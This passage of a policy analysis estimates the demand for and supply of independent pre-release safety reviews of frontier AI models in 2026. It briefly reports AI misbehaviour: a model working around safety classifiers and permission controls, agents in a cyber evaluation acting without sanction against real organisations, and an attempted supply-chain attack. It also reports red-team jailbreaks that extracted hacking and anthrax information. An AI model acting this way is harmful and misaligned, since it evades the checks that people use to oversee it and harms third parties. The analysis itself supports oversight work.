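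Capability is also a poor guide to behaviour. Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model, but the company judged that its risk from unintended behaviour, though very low, was higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A review rule based only on capability would have left the developer's own testers to examine that increase.

A review of every changed version would catch harm from small updates. In June 2025 OpenAI released a new o4-mini snapshot meant only to improve the length of the model's answers. It rolled the snapshot back less than a week later because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. No outside reviewer could have tested every such change in advance. OpenAI updated its main chat model in place five times between February and early August 2026, and its *Deployment safety* lists two more updates to GPT-6 models in October.

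Changes can also happen without a new model. In January 2026 OpenAI unintentionally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time at one setting, and restored it in early February. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders use automated measurements to detect such changes, and mention an early tool, stampr-AI, that checks whether the model behind a company's service is still the same. A tool like that could show that an earlier review has expired, and people would only need to look at the changes that matter.

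SB 53 falls between the two rules. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so reviewers cannot review every version. They can instead test once how dangerous cheap fine-tuning could make the original. Similarly, according to Brundage and colleagues, before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to criticise its assessment of how far fine-tuning could raise the models' dangerous capabilities.

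The choice of which event triggers a review also affects when the review is due. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June, and general release followed 13 days later, on 9 July. For Mythos, a public version came about two months after the limited preview. A rule tied to general release would give reviewers this extra time, but selected customers would already be using the model. The earliest practical trigger is first internal use, but outsiders usually don't know when that happens.

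### Counting a variant as part of a review

The EU Code already lets developers skip outside evaluation of a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been through the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. In either case, the developer must know its design, abilities and safeguards well. The new model must not bring materially different ways of causing harm, must score at most negligibly higher on quick benchmark tests, and must have no known differences that would raise the risk.

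Anthropic uses similar reasoning. It found that Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher risk thresholds for biological and chemical weapons or for autonomous research, and concluded that the less capable Sonnet 5.5 did not either. On Anthropic's capability index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic used only automated tests of its biological and chemical abilities, without human experts or participants.

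Haiku 5.5 also shows where the reasoning can fail. According to Anthropic, it outscored Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting how RNA sequences behave, in one part of a single test. The higher score probably matters little for safety, because the model struggled to turn its predictions into new designs, but on a strict reading of the Code it could be enough to lose the exemption. Anthropic also notes that a less capable model can still behave in ways nobody intended, so reviewers have to repeat the behavioural tests.

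OpenAI gives its variants different levels of documentation. GPT-6 Cyber has its own system card, whereas GPT-6.1 Terra has an addendum to the card for Astra. In 2025, o3-pro, which used the same underlying model as o3 but thought for longer, had no card of its own, and OpenAI referred readers to the one for o3. However, a document's length doesn't show how much testing OpenAI did, and OpenAI also revises cards when the model hasn't changed. It updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify its description of the alignment tests.

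Reviewers can work out a weight by listing the tasks they would have to repeat. The table does this using the expected hours for each task in a moderate review, about 4,700 in total. The share of each task that carries over is a guess.

| Kind of model | Work to repeat | Hours | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no gain over the developer's best | All of the set-up and behaviour tests; half of the scoping, safeguard attacks, transcripts and report; a quarter of the capability tests | 1,570 | 1/3 |
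| Version trained for one specialism | All of the set-up and the capability tests in that field; half of the behaviour tests and report; a quarter of the safeguard attacks and of the work to draw out best performance | 1,210 | 1/4 |
| Same model with new safeguards | All of the set-up and safeguard attacks; half of the report | 960 | 1/5 |
| Small update in place | Two people rerun automated tests for a week | 80 | 1/50 |

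Anthropic's Fable models fall in the third row. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two share an underlying model, and Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Reviewers who have examined Mythos therefore mostly need to attack Fable's safeguards. Reviewers who start with Fable can't easily see what the model would do without those safeguards.

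The count gives no separate weight to settings, such as a "pro" mode that gives the same model more thinking time, or the healthcare configurations of Astra and Sol that Releasebot lists. That's a simplification, because a model that thinks for longer can do more, and a good review would test it at its highest setting in the first place.

For the two companies with the fullest release lists, weighting reduces the number of full reviews needed from 43 to about 19. OpenAI released 17 new models and Anthropic 13. Of these 30, 11 were gains, which count as one full review each, and the other 19 count as a third of a review each. The new models therefore need 11 + (19 × 1/3), or about 17 full reviews, an average weight of 0.58. The 13 specialised, re-safeguarded and updated versions add only 1.5 more.

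The weights assume someone has already reviewed the stronger model properly. If the review of Opus 5.5 missed something, the short review of Sonnet 5.5 would probably miss it too. According to miclchen, "substantially novel systems" often need at least 20 business days under the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, which is consistent with spending less time on models that are not novel.

### Models inside the company

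Release dates are a poor guide to internal use. On the day it released Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal deployment had caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission controls. Staff had therefore been using the model before its release. The reported rate, under 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, is not enough to work out how many weeks the model was in use or how many versions came before it.

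Nobody outside the companies knows how many models they use internally without ever releasing them. These could include experimental models, models too expensive to sell, and early versions of later products. METR got a partial view in early 2026, when four companies each let it test their most capable internal models. That suggests each company has at least one important internal model at any time, though some may have been released later.

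Under SB 53, large developers must regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use. The state may therefore learn more than the public, which doesn't see the summaries and so can't use them to count models.

Counts from published releases are also too low because they can miss reviews needed for internal use. A model that staff use for four months before its release is counted once, on the release date, although the company may have needed a review when internal use began. The developer has often trained the model further by the time of release, so part of the earlier review has to be repeated. The estimate treats the released version as a new model without a gain and gives the repeat a weight of 1/3.

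The estimate assumes one full review a year for models that are never released at each of the five American companies on the shortest list. This is the weakest figure in the count. It would be too low if, for instance, each company's research teams relied on a new internal model every quarter.

### A narrow, a middle and a wide count

The narrow rule requires a review when one of the five American companies releases a model that advances its own frontier. The middle rule covers every new general-purpose model from eight developers, with a weight of 1/3 for models that do not advance their developer's frontier. The wide rule covers 15 developers and includes every new or changed version and the first internal use of a model. Its count assumes that the seven additional developers each release one model a year that needs a full review, and that the six developers with assumed release rates make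 changed versions as often as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

| | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Gains, at full weight | 20 | 29 | 36 |
| Other new models, at 1/3 | – | 37 × 1/3 = 12 | 12 |
| Specialised, re-safeguarded and updated versions | – | – | 6 |
| Repeat reviews after first internal use | – | – | 36 × 1/3 = 12 |
| Models that stay internal | – | – | 5 |
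| **Full reviews due in 2026** | **20** | **41** | **71** |

The narrow count of 20 reviews consists of 11 for OpenAI and Anthropic, taken from the release list, and nine for Google, Meta and xAI, based on the assumed rates. Treating Opus 5.5 as a gain would raise the narrow count to 21. If Google matched OpenAI's six gains, the narrow and middle counts would each rise by three.

The middle count depends more on the rates assumed for the other developers. Google, Meta, xAI and the three Chinese companies account for 24 of its 41 reviews, and OpenAI and Anthropic account for the other 17. The wide count is the least certain, because nobody can check the 17 reviews in its last two rows against a public list. If each of the five American companies kept four models internal instead of one, the wide count would be 86.

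## Counting the reviewer-hours available

Between 20 and 71 full reviews were due in 2026, depending on the rule. Whether outsiders could have done them depends on how many qualified people work outside the developers and how much of their year they spend on reviews. UK AISI publishes a rough count of its technical staff. For the other reviewers, headcount is either estimated from a budget or assumed.

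The count excludes several groups that could be mistaken for reviewers. It leaves out Microsoft's red team because the company invests in OpenAI and develops its own models. It also leaves out the British AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems for customers. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts that industry at 12,500 jobs, but most of those people presumably check ordinary business software and have never tried to get a dangerous capability out of a frontier model.

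Ten other countries have set up institutes like the British one, but they seldom get models early. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Staff without access to a model can't add to the hours available for reviewing it.

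### The British institute

The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million per financial year. DSIT (2026), the science ministry that housed the institute in 2025–26, gives the same headcount in its annual report. The AI minister also put it at "over a hundred" in a speech on 12 October (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The institute had just over 30 technical researchers in the spring of 2024 (AI Security Institute, 2024), so the team has roughly tripled in about two years.

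The Star gives a lower number, roughly 100 employees in all, which would include policy and operations staff. The Institute for Progress puts the ratio at organisations like UK AISI at six to ten technical people for each support worker. At that ratio, about 86 to 91 of the 100 would be technical staff. The official figures are more recent and more specific, so the estimate uses 100 technical staff as its middle value, with a low of 85 and a high of 120.

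The institute's budget is a poor guide to its headcount. Below senior leadership, the top salary is £145,000, and the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600. If all 100 technical staff received both, they would cost about £17 million, a quarter of the £66 million annual funding. The rest has to cover other expenses such as computing, policy staff and grants to outside researchers. Dividing the whole budget by the cost of a researcher would therefore overstate the number of reviewers by several hundred.

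On 24 October, the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent it over three years, its annual funding would rise by about 60 per cent, but its technical staff might grow by much less. Anyone hired with the money would start too late to review models in 2026.

### The American centre

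CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spending over two years.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows the administration's request raising CAISSI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, while the Institute for Progress gives the request as $27 million. The increase would pay for testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analysing Chinese models and tracking AI progress. It would have to fit into a smaller total, because the House of Representatives' draft budget would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million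 to $725.4 million. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Legislators disagree about how much money the centre needs. A bill to give it a permanent legal basis provides $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what it would need, according to FedScoop.

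The Institute for Progress has published the most detailed estimate. It listed the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the centre and estimated how many staff each would need, at a cost of about $350,000 per person. It based the staffing levels on conversations with members of leading evaluation organisations and compared its figures with those of peers such as UK AISI.

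A "limited" centre at $26 million a year could run core evaluations on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would drop many secondary tasks. An "equipped" centre at $84 million could do everything in the plan, with more tests, run more often. The table converts the equipped centre's budget into a number of staff.

| Work of an equipped centre | Cost per year | Person-years at $350,000 |
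|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring the field and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, support staff, overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million | – |
| **Total** | **Up to $84 million** | **149, plus support staff** |

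The institute calculates the last cost line from ratios. It adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then 10 per cent of salaries for other overheads, then 10 per cent for contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. Applying these ratios to the $52 million in the first four lines gives $74–79 million, so they explain most but not all of the published $84 million.

The 39 person-years for monitoring and running evaluations come to about 70,500 hours. That's an upper limit on review time, because those person-years also cover research on how other countries use AI and help with setting up a network for infrastructure companies to share warnings about AI-enabled attacks. The estimate also depends on the institute's judgement of how many people each task needs, and the institute is arguing for a bigger centre.

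The equipped version's budget can help estimate the present version's staff. Its $84 million supports 149 people in the four lines of work, or about $565,000 of total budget per person. At that rate, $10 million supports 18 people and $15 million supports 27. The estimate uses a low value of 15, because ABC News reports departures from the centre, a middle value of 20, and a high value of 27.

### The smaller reviewers

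METR thought its risk assessment work could use $5 million in 2026, which would pay for 12 or 13 people. The estimate uses 12, and the range is 8 to 16 because METR may have raised less than $5 million or borrowed staff from its other teams.

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The estimate assumes that 20 of its staff (range 10 to 40) have the technical skills to review a model. The estimate excludes the independent experts the Commission can appoint, because many would come from organisations already counted. For Apollo Research, it assumes eight people (range 5 to 12) who mainly evaluate models.

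Contracted specialists in biology and cyber security are the hardest reviewers to count. They include staff at SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5, and at Irregular, which has worked on cyber tests with UK AISI, but many are individuals who work for a few days at a time. The estimate assumes they work a total of eight person-years, or 14,400 hours, with a range of three to 16 person-years. Eight person-years would cover about 33 limited reviews of 440 hours each, enough for one biology review and one cyber review for each of 16 models.

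### Who is qualified

A qualified reviewer needs to know the subject, know how to get the best out of a model, and be independent of its developer. Few people meet all three conditions. The Star describes four AI experts at UK AISI who used an algorithm that sent a chatbot thousands of prompts to get it to explain how to make anthrax. They were skilled at breaking the safeguards, but judging whether the instructions would work takes a microbiologist, who may not know how to get past a refusal.

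Skilled testers also find more per hour. The institute's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking advice in about six hours. Suppose that is the team's average time, and that a competent but less practised tester averages 60 hours. By the formula for the chance of missing a weakness, the tester would have less than a 10 per cent chance of success in six hours, against 63 per cent for the red team. Ten such testers might just make up for the lack of one expert in this case, but they would miss a weakness that only the expert would think to look for.

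Pay keeps many qualified people out. Most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026). The top figure is about $195,000, almost exactly the top salary on the ordinary American federal scale. The Star reports that many of the institute's staff have given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Going from $2 million a year to the top of the institute's scale is a pay cut of about 90 per cent.

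Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told Congress in July that testers are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in private companies. He proposed "tours of duty", in which experts join the government for a limited time. These tours bring in people who would never take a permanent job, but some of their hours go to preparation. If a tour lasts two years, and vetting, training and learning the test software take the first three months, an eighth of the tour is gone before the first review. The institute has grown since 2024, so low pay hasn't stopped recruitment, though it probably determines who applies.

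Security clearance excludes more candidates. The institute's programme manager must get a government clearance, which the institute sponsors, and applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the past five years. That would rule out most American and European specialists who hadn't already moved there. The institute evidently makes exceptions, since it may offer roles to people of any nationality, and an American who joined after Harvard leads its red team. Clearance can also help in reviewing biological and cyber threats, because cleared reviewers can use classified information that METR and Apollo probably can't see.

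Conflicts of interest matter because much of the best experience comes from working for a developer. The institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director held senior posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, in May 2026, looked likely to reach $900 billion. The conflict-of-interest rule can therefore cost a candidate far more than the difference in salary.

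A reviewer who keeps shares in one developer could still review the others. But if one biologist on a team of four has to sit out a review, the team loses a quarter of its hours for that developer, and there may be no replacement. The EU Code excuses developers who can't find a qualified evaluator, so a shortage of specialists can cancel a review as well as delay it.

Demand from elsewhere in government is also growing. In October, HM Treasury announced a package that includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £60 million for a cyber defence programme and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. All three will probably recruit from the small group of biologists and security experts who understand AI. The United States can partly address this shortage because other departments already employ specialists in weapons of mass destruction. The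 Institute for Progress expects CAISI to develop tests for those risks with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would add expert hours without new hires.

### The share of the year spent on reviews

A person-year of 1,800 hours fits the institute's working conditions quite well. Its staff get at least 25 days of annual leave and eight public holidays, and can take five days for training and three for volunteering. Subtracting these from 260 weekdays leaves 219 working days, or 1,752 hours.

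Most of those hours go into other work. The AI Security Institute lists research on topics including the alignment and control of AI systems, human influence, and how society can adapt to AI. It also advises ministers, works with foreign governments and gives grants. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists the institute's ten main achievements, which include tests of frontier models but also a persuasion study with more than 76,000 participants, open software for evaluators, and exercises to prepare officials for a crisis.

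The AI Security Institute's publications give a rough idea of the balance. It published 41 blog posts between the start of February and 26 October 2026. Four of them, about 10 per cent, each report tests of one named model (Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra). That share is a poor measure of time, because much of the testing before release never becomes public and a post about a new research tool can take longer to produce than a test.

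The Institute for Progress's staffing plan suggests a higher share. Of the 149 people in its four lines of work, 39, or 26 per cent, would monitor the field and run evaluations. The share for reviews alone would be lower, because those 39 people would also study foreign AI use. The American centre would do less basic research than UK AISI does.

The number of models tested is another check. UK AISI had tested more than 30 by December 2025, a running total over about two years. Its technical staff grew from about 30 to about 100 in that time, so an average of 60 is reasonable. Sixty people working for two years supply 216,000 hours, or 7,200 for each of 30 models. The share of time spent on reviews then determines how long each model took:

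| Share of technical staff time | Hours per model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 720 |
| 20% | 1,440 |
| 30% | 2,160 |

Four limited reviews would take 1,760 hours, or 24 per cent of the 7,200. UK AISI probably spent less than that on many models, because its testing windows were often a week or less and some of the 30 models may have had only automated tests. A share above 30 per cent therefore seems unlikely, given the number of models and the short windows.

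The estimate assumes that UK AISI spends 20 per cent of its technical time running tests, with a range from 10 to 30 per cent. The middle value also leaves time for other work. If UK AISI spends 1.8 times as much time building tests as running them, the ratio in the Institute for Progress's plan, then building tests takes 36 per cent and leaves 44 per cent for research, management and advice to government. Building tests does take a lot of time, since UK AISI reported that its first suites took "thousands of hours".

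At 20 per cent, 100 staff supply 36,000 review hours a year, enough for 25 models at 1,440 hours each, compared with about 15 a year in 2024 and 2025. The share could also fall. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more to support British assurance firms and research on verifying AI systems, and note that moving away from pre-release testing would free staff for this. They also warn against overstretching the technical team.

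The estimate uses the same shares for CAISSI and the AI Office, which also write guidance and deal with industry and other governments. CAISSI's output is consistent with these shares. If 20 people did its 40 or more evaluations over two years while spending a fifth of their time on reviews, each evaluation took at most 360 hours on average, slightly less than a limited review.

The estimate uses a higher share of staff time for METR and Apollo because it counts only their staff who mainly do assessments. It assumes that these staff spend half their time on reviews (range 30 to 70 per cent) and the rest on new methods, tasks and fundraising. For METR, this gives 10,800 hours in the middle case.

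Adding up METR's published work in 2026 gives a similar figure. Its first review of several companies took perhaps 2,800 hours, and if the second took as long, the two took 5,600. Four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, at an assumed 500 hours each, add 2,000. Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would add about 900 at the rate for a limited review. The total is about 8,500 hours, excluding unpublished work.

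For contracted specialists, the estimate has already converted their work into person-years of reviewing, so their share is 100 per cent.

### Hours lost in 2026

In April a new director took over CAISI and lost the post within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has since served as acting director. Testers can keep working without a permanent director, but someone has to agree terms with developers, choose which models to examine and persuade good staff to stay.

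The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News. Its staff may have done as many hours of testing as before, but other reviewers can't build on results they haven't seen, so they may repeat the work.

UK AISI lost review time in September, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. That was about 12 working days, or 5 per cent of the working year, and OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models in roughly the same period. Staff could work on older models or build tests, but they couldn't save the unused review hours for later. The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so this could happen again.

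The other loss followed an accident that the AI Security Institute disclosed. During a routine cyber evaluation in the summer, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a later post, the institute examined why Claude Mythos 5 attempted a software supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

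The most dangerous tests, which give a model hacking tools and a realistic network to attack, have to wait for a safer environment. If the institute paused them for ten weeks and they normally take a fifth of its review hours, it lost about 1,600 hours. It lost up to 1,900 more in the 17 days without new models. Together these losses are about a tenth of the 36,000 hours, so the estimate deducts a tenth from UK AISI's hours in the low and middle cases. It leaves out the time staff spent investigating the incident and rebuilding the test environment, since most of them were probably engineers who don't carry out reviews.

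### Low, middle and high supply

The table multiplies each headcount by 1,800 hours and by the share of time spent on reviews. Each cell gives the low, middle and high values in that order.

| Reviewer | Qualified staff | Share of time on reviews | Review hours in 2026 | Basis for headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 85 / 100 / 120 | 10 / 20 / 30% | 15,300 / 36,000 / 64,800 | Published |
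| CAISSI | 15 / 20 / 27 | 10 / 20 / 30% | 2,700 / 7,200 / 14,600 | Worked back from budget |
| EU AI Office | 10 / 20 / 40 | 10 / 20 / 30% | 1,800 / 7,200 / 21,600 | Assumed |
| METR | 8 / 12 / 16 | 30 / 50 / 70% | 4,300 / 10,800 / 20,200 | Worked back from budget |
| Apollo Research | 5 / 8 / 12 | 30 / 50 / 70% | 2,700 / 7,200 / 15,100 | Assumed |
| Contracted biology and cyber specialists | 3 / 8 / 16 | 100% | 5,400 / 14,400 / 28,800 | Assumed |
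| Lost at UK AISI | – | – | −1,500 / −3,600 / 0 | Calculated above |
| **Total** | | | **30,700 / 79,200 / 165,100** | |

These hours exclude test-building. Without it, a limited review needs 440 hours, a moderate one 4,700 and a deep one 19,800.

UK AISI supplies about two-fifths of the middle total, so the share of its staff time spent on reviews matters more than any other number in the table. Each additional percentage point adds 1,800 hours, as much as a full-time reviewer works in a year. The three rows with assumed headcounts supply 28,800 hours, a little over a third of the middle total. Doubling all three would raise the middle total to 108,000 hours, still far below the high figure.

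The total also doesn't show how the hours differ between specialisms. The next table divides the middle figure between five fields. It assumes that UK AISI and the AI Office split their hours equally between all five, and that CAISI splits its hours equally between cyber, biology and chemistry, and safeguards. METR and Apollo work only on autonomy and behaviour, and the contractors split their time between biology and cyber.

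| Specialism | Hours in the middle case | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, AI research and misaligned behaviour | 25,900 | 14 |
| Cyberattacks | 17,500 | 10 |
| Biology and chemistry | 17,500 | 10 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 10,300 | 6 |
| Manipulation of people | 7,900 | 4 |

Manipulation has the fewest hours because, on these assumptions, only UK AISI and the AI Office cover it. The American budget request doesn't list it among the threats CAISI would test for. Safeguards have the next fewest, although a good machine-learning engineer could probably learn that work in months. A shortage of biologists would take longest to fix, because a biologist who can tell a protocol that works from one that only looks plausible has usually spent years in a laboratory.

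Qualified outsiders could supply about 31,000 hours of review in 2026 in the low case, 79,000 in the middle case and 165,000 in the high case, or 17, 44 and 92 person-years. The low and high totals are unlikely, because each requires the figures in every row to be wrong in the same direction. We keep the full range because the shares of time could well all be wrong in the same direction, since they depend on the same guess about how evaluators divide their year.

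## Comparing demand with supply for 2026

In the middle case, outside reviewers had about 79,200 hours for reviews in 2026. Each load in the table below is the hours needed divided by that figure. Under the narrow, middle and wide rules, 20, 41 and 71 full reviews are due. Each full review takes 1,760 hours as four limited reviews or 4,700 hours as one moderate review. Deep reviews take 19,800 hours for each of the 5, 8 or 15 developers covered. The hours needed and the hours available both exclude test-building.

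| Depth | Narrow rule | Middle rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, all four risks | 35,200 hours, load **0.44** | 72,200 hours, load **0.91** | 125,000 hours, load **1.58** |
| Moderate | 94,000 hours, load **1.19** | 192,700 hours, load **2.43** | 333,700 hours, load **4.21** |
| Deep | 99,000 hours, load **1.25** | 158,400 hours, load **2.00** | 297,000 hours, load **3.75** |

Only two of the nine combinations fit within the available reviewer-hours, and both use limited reviews rather than moderate or deep ones. Reviewers had ample time for a limited review of every model that advanced the frontier of one of the five big American developers. They had barely enough time for a limited review of every new general-purpose model from eight developers.

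Demand under the narrow rule comes closest to supply. With 79,200 hours, reviewers could have given 16 of the 20 models it covers a moderate review and the other four nothing. They could instead have given 14 a moderate review and six a limited one, which seems the better use of the time.

The load of 0.91 stays below 1 only if a limited review of one risk averages less than about 480 hours. The estimate is 440 hours, with a range from 70 to 810. The load of 0.44 is much safer, since it rises only to 0.82 even at 810 hours.

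The supply figure is also uncertain. At the low figure of 30,700 hours, none of the nine combinations fits, and even limited reviews under the narrow rule have a load of 1.15. At the high figure of 165,100 hours, six fit, all except moderate reviews under the middle and wide rules and deep reviews of all 15 developers.

### Which inputs move the load most

The next table starts from the central case in the first table, where reviews are moderate, the middle rule applies and the load is 2.43. Each row changes one input and holds the others fixed. Inputs with no range in the earlier estimates vary from half to double their starting value.

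| Input | Range | Lowest load | Highest load | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per moderate review | 1,600 to 7,800 | 0.83 | 4.04 | 3.2 |
| Rule for what makes a review due | 20 to 71 reviews | 1.19 | 4.21 | 3.0 |
| Share of staff time spent on reviews | 10 to 30% at government bodies, 30 to 70% at METR and Apollo | 1.76 | 3.97 | 2.2 |
| Release rates assumed for six developers | Half to double | 1.72 | 3.86 | 2.1 |
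| Number of qualified staff | Low to high for every reviewer | 1.65 | 3.59 | 1.9 |
| Weight of a new model that is no gain | 1/6 to 2/3 | 2.08 | 3.20 | 1.1 |
| Hours lost at UK AISI | None to double | 2.33 | 2.55 | 0.2 |

Hours per review are the only input that can bring the load below 1 on its own. The average would have to fall below about 1,930 hours, little more than the 1,760 for four limited reviews, which would leave almost no time for the extra work in a moderate one. The average is more likely to rise. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

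Unlike the other inputs, the second is one a regulator can choose. Moving from the middle rule to the narrow one halves the load, and a favourable share of staff time would then bring it down to 0.86. Recruitment alone would take much longer. Closing the gap under the middle rule takes another 113,500 hours a year, or 63 full-time reviewers. If new staff spent a fifth of their time on reviews, as the estimate assumes for UK AISI, governments would have to hire about 315 people.

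The hours lost at UK AISI barely matter over a year. They matter more in the weeks when they fall.

### Why a yearly load below 1 can still fail

A yearly load treats an hour in August as if it could serve a model that arrives in November. Reviewers have only the testing window, so the number of people who must work at the same time is:

Staff needed at once = hours ÷ (window in working days × 8)

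A 3,000-hour review takes about 19 people over 20 working days and 125 people over three. The table rounds up to whole people.

| Review | 20 working days | 10 working days | 3 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited, one risk (440 hours) | 3 | 6 | 19 |
| Limited, four risks (1,760 hours) | 11 | 22 | 74 |
| 3,000 hours | 19 | 38 | 125 |
| Moderate (4,700 hours) | 30 | 59 | 196 |

The middle supply figure represents 168 qualified people, most of whom spend most of their time on other work, so it is equivalent to 44 people reviewing full-time. A moderate review in three days would therefore need more qualified people than there are.

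Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 for a review of how far the model might speed up AI research, and METR tested the model on five tasks (METR, 2026). If this took as many reviewer-hours as an average limited review, METR needed five or six full-time people, and its assessment staff supply the equivalent of about six.

Review windows overlapped in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's new frontier model and Sol as its model for everyday work. Mythos and Astra therefore count as full reviews and Sol as a third of one.

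If each company had given reviewers ten working days, ending the day before release, Anthropic's window would have run from 26 October to 6 November and OpenAI's from 3 to 16 November. During the overlap, from 3 to 6 November, limited reviews of Mythos and Astra alone would have needed 44 people, the entire pool of reviewers. Adding Sol, as the middle rule requires, raises the number to 51. Yet the yearly loads for these two cases are 0.44 and 0.91.

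Review windows of 20 working days would cut the number of people needed from 51 to 26, which is within the available supply. Moderate reviews would still exceed the supply, because the two windows would overlap by 14 working days and the teams would together need about 69 people.

Reviewers can put in more hours for a few weeks by dropping their other work, but research and test-building then stop, and the same few organisations have to do this each time. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers tests of Anthropic's model by METR and UK AISI, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers UK AISI's findings on OpenAI's. METR also published a long assessment of Anthropic on 5 November and an update on public models on 20 November. The update names 11 contributors, about the number of people estimated to work on all of METR's risk assessments, though some contributors may work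 on other teams.

Reviewers' work is also spread unevenly within a testing window. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings on 30 October. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, had refused only 2.1 per cent of requests in a test of evading DNA-synthesis screening, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI sent new configurations on 6 November, and the updated variant refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November.

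That was 15 working days, and the review changed the model before release. But the second round of tests began one working day before Anthropic's launch, on a date nobody could have scheduled in October. A team that had promised those days to another developer would have had to break that promise or turn down the tests.

### How long models would wait

Suppose instead that developers held each model until reviewers were free. For a single team that takes one model at a time, queueing theory gives:

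Mean wait = load × review time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

At a load of 0.5, the average model waits half a review time before its review starts. At 0.8 it waits two review times, and at 0.9 it waits 4.5. The wait grows quickly because a team that is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog.

The result assumes that models arrive randomly and independently, that every review takes the same amount of time, and that the team reviews models in the order they arrive. It is also a long-run average, so the wait in a single year may be very different. No model would wait at any load below 1 if models arrived at perfectly even intervals, but the wait is longer than the formula gives if rivals time their launches in response to each other.

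All 44 full-time equivalents working as one team could finish a limited review of four risks in five working days. Under the middle rule, the load is 0.91, and the formula gives an average wait of about 5.1 review times, or 26 working days. The 41 reviews represent 29 full reviews and 37 that are a third as long. Allowing for that mix shortens the wait to about 20 days, which is the entire testing window that the EU Code gives as an example. Under the narrow rule, the load is 0.44 and the wait is two days.

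No real team of 44 works like this. If separate teams worked on separate models, each model would wait less time, but each review would take longer. Developers would also be unlikely to hold a finished model for a month. They would more probably release it on schedule, and reviewers would cut their work short or skip it, so there would be missing reviews instead of a queue.

Waiting also lets reviews go out of date. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and updated both on 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Reviewers who began a 20-day review on launch day would have been just past halfway when the models changed.

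### The shortage of manipulation specialists

The loads so far are calculated as if any reviewer could do any task. Dividing the hours by specialism changes the comparison, even for limited reviews under the middle rule. Of the 1,760 hours for each model, about 210 go to attacking safeguards, leaving about 390 for each of the four risks.

| Specialism | Hours needed | Hours available | Load |
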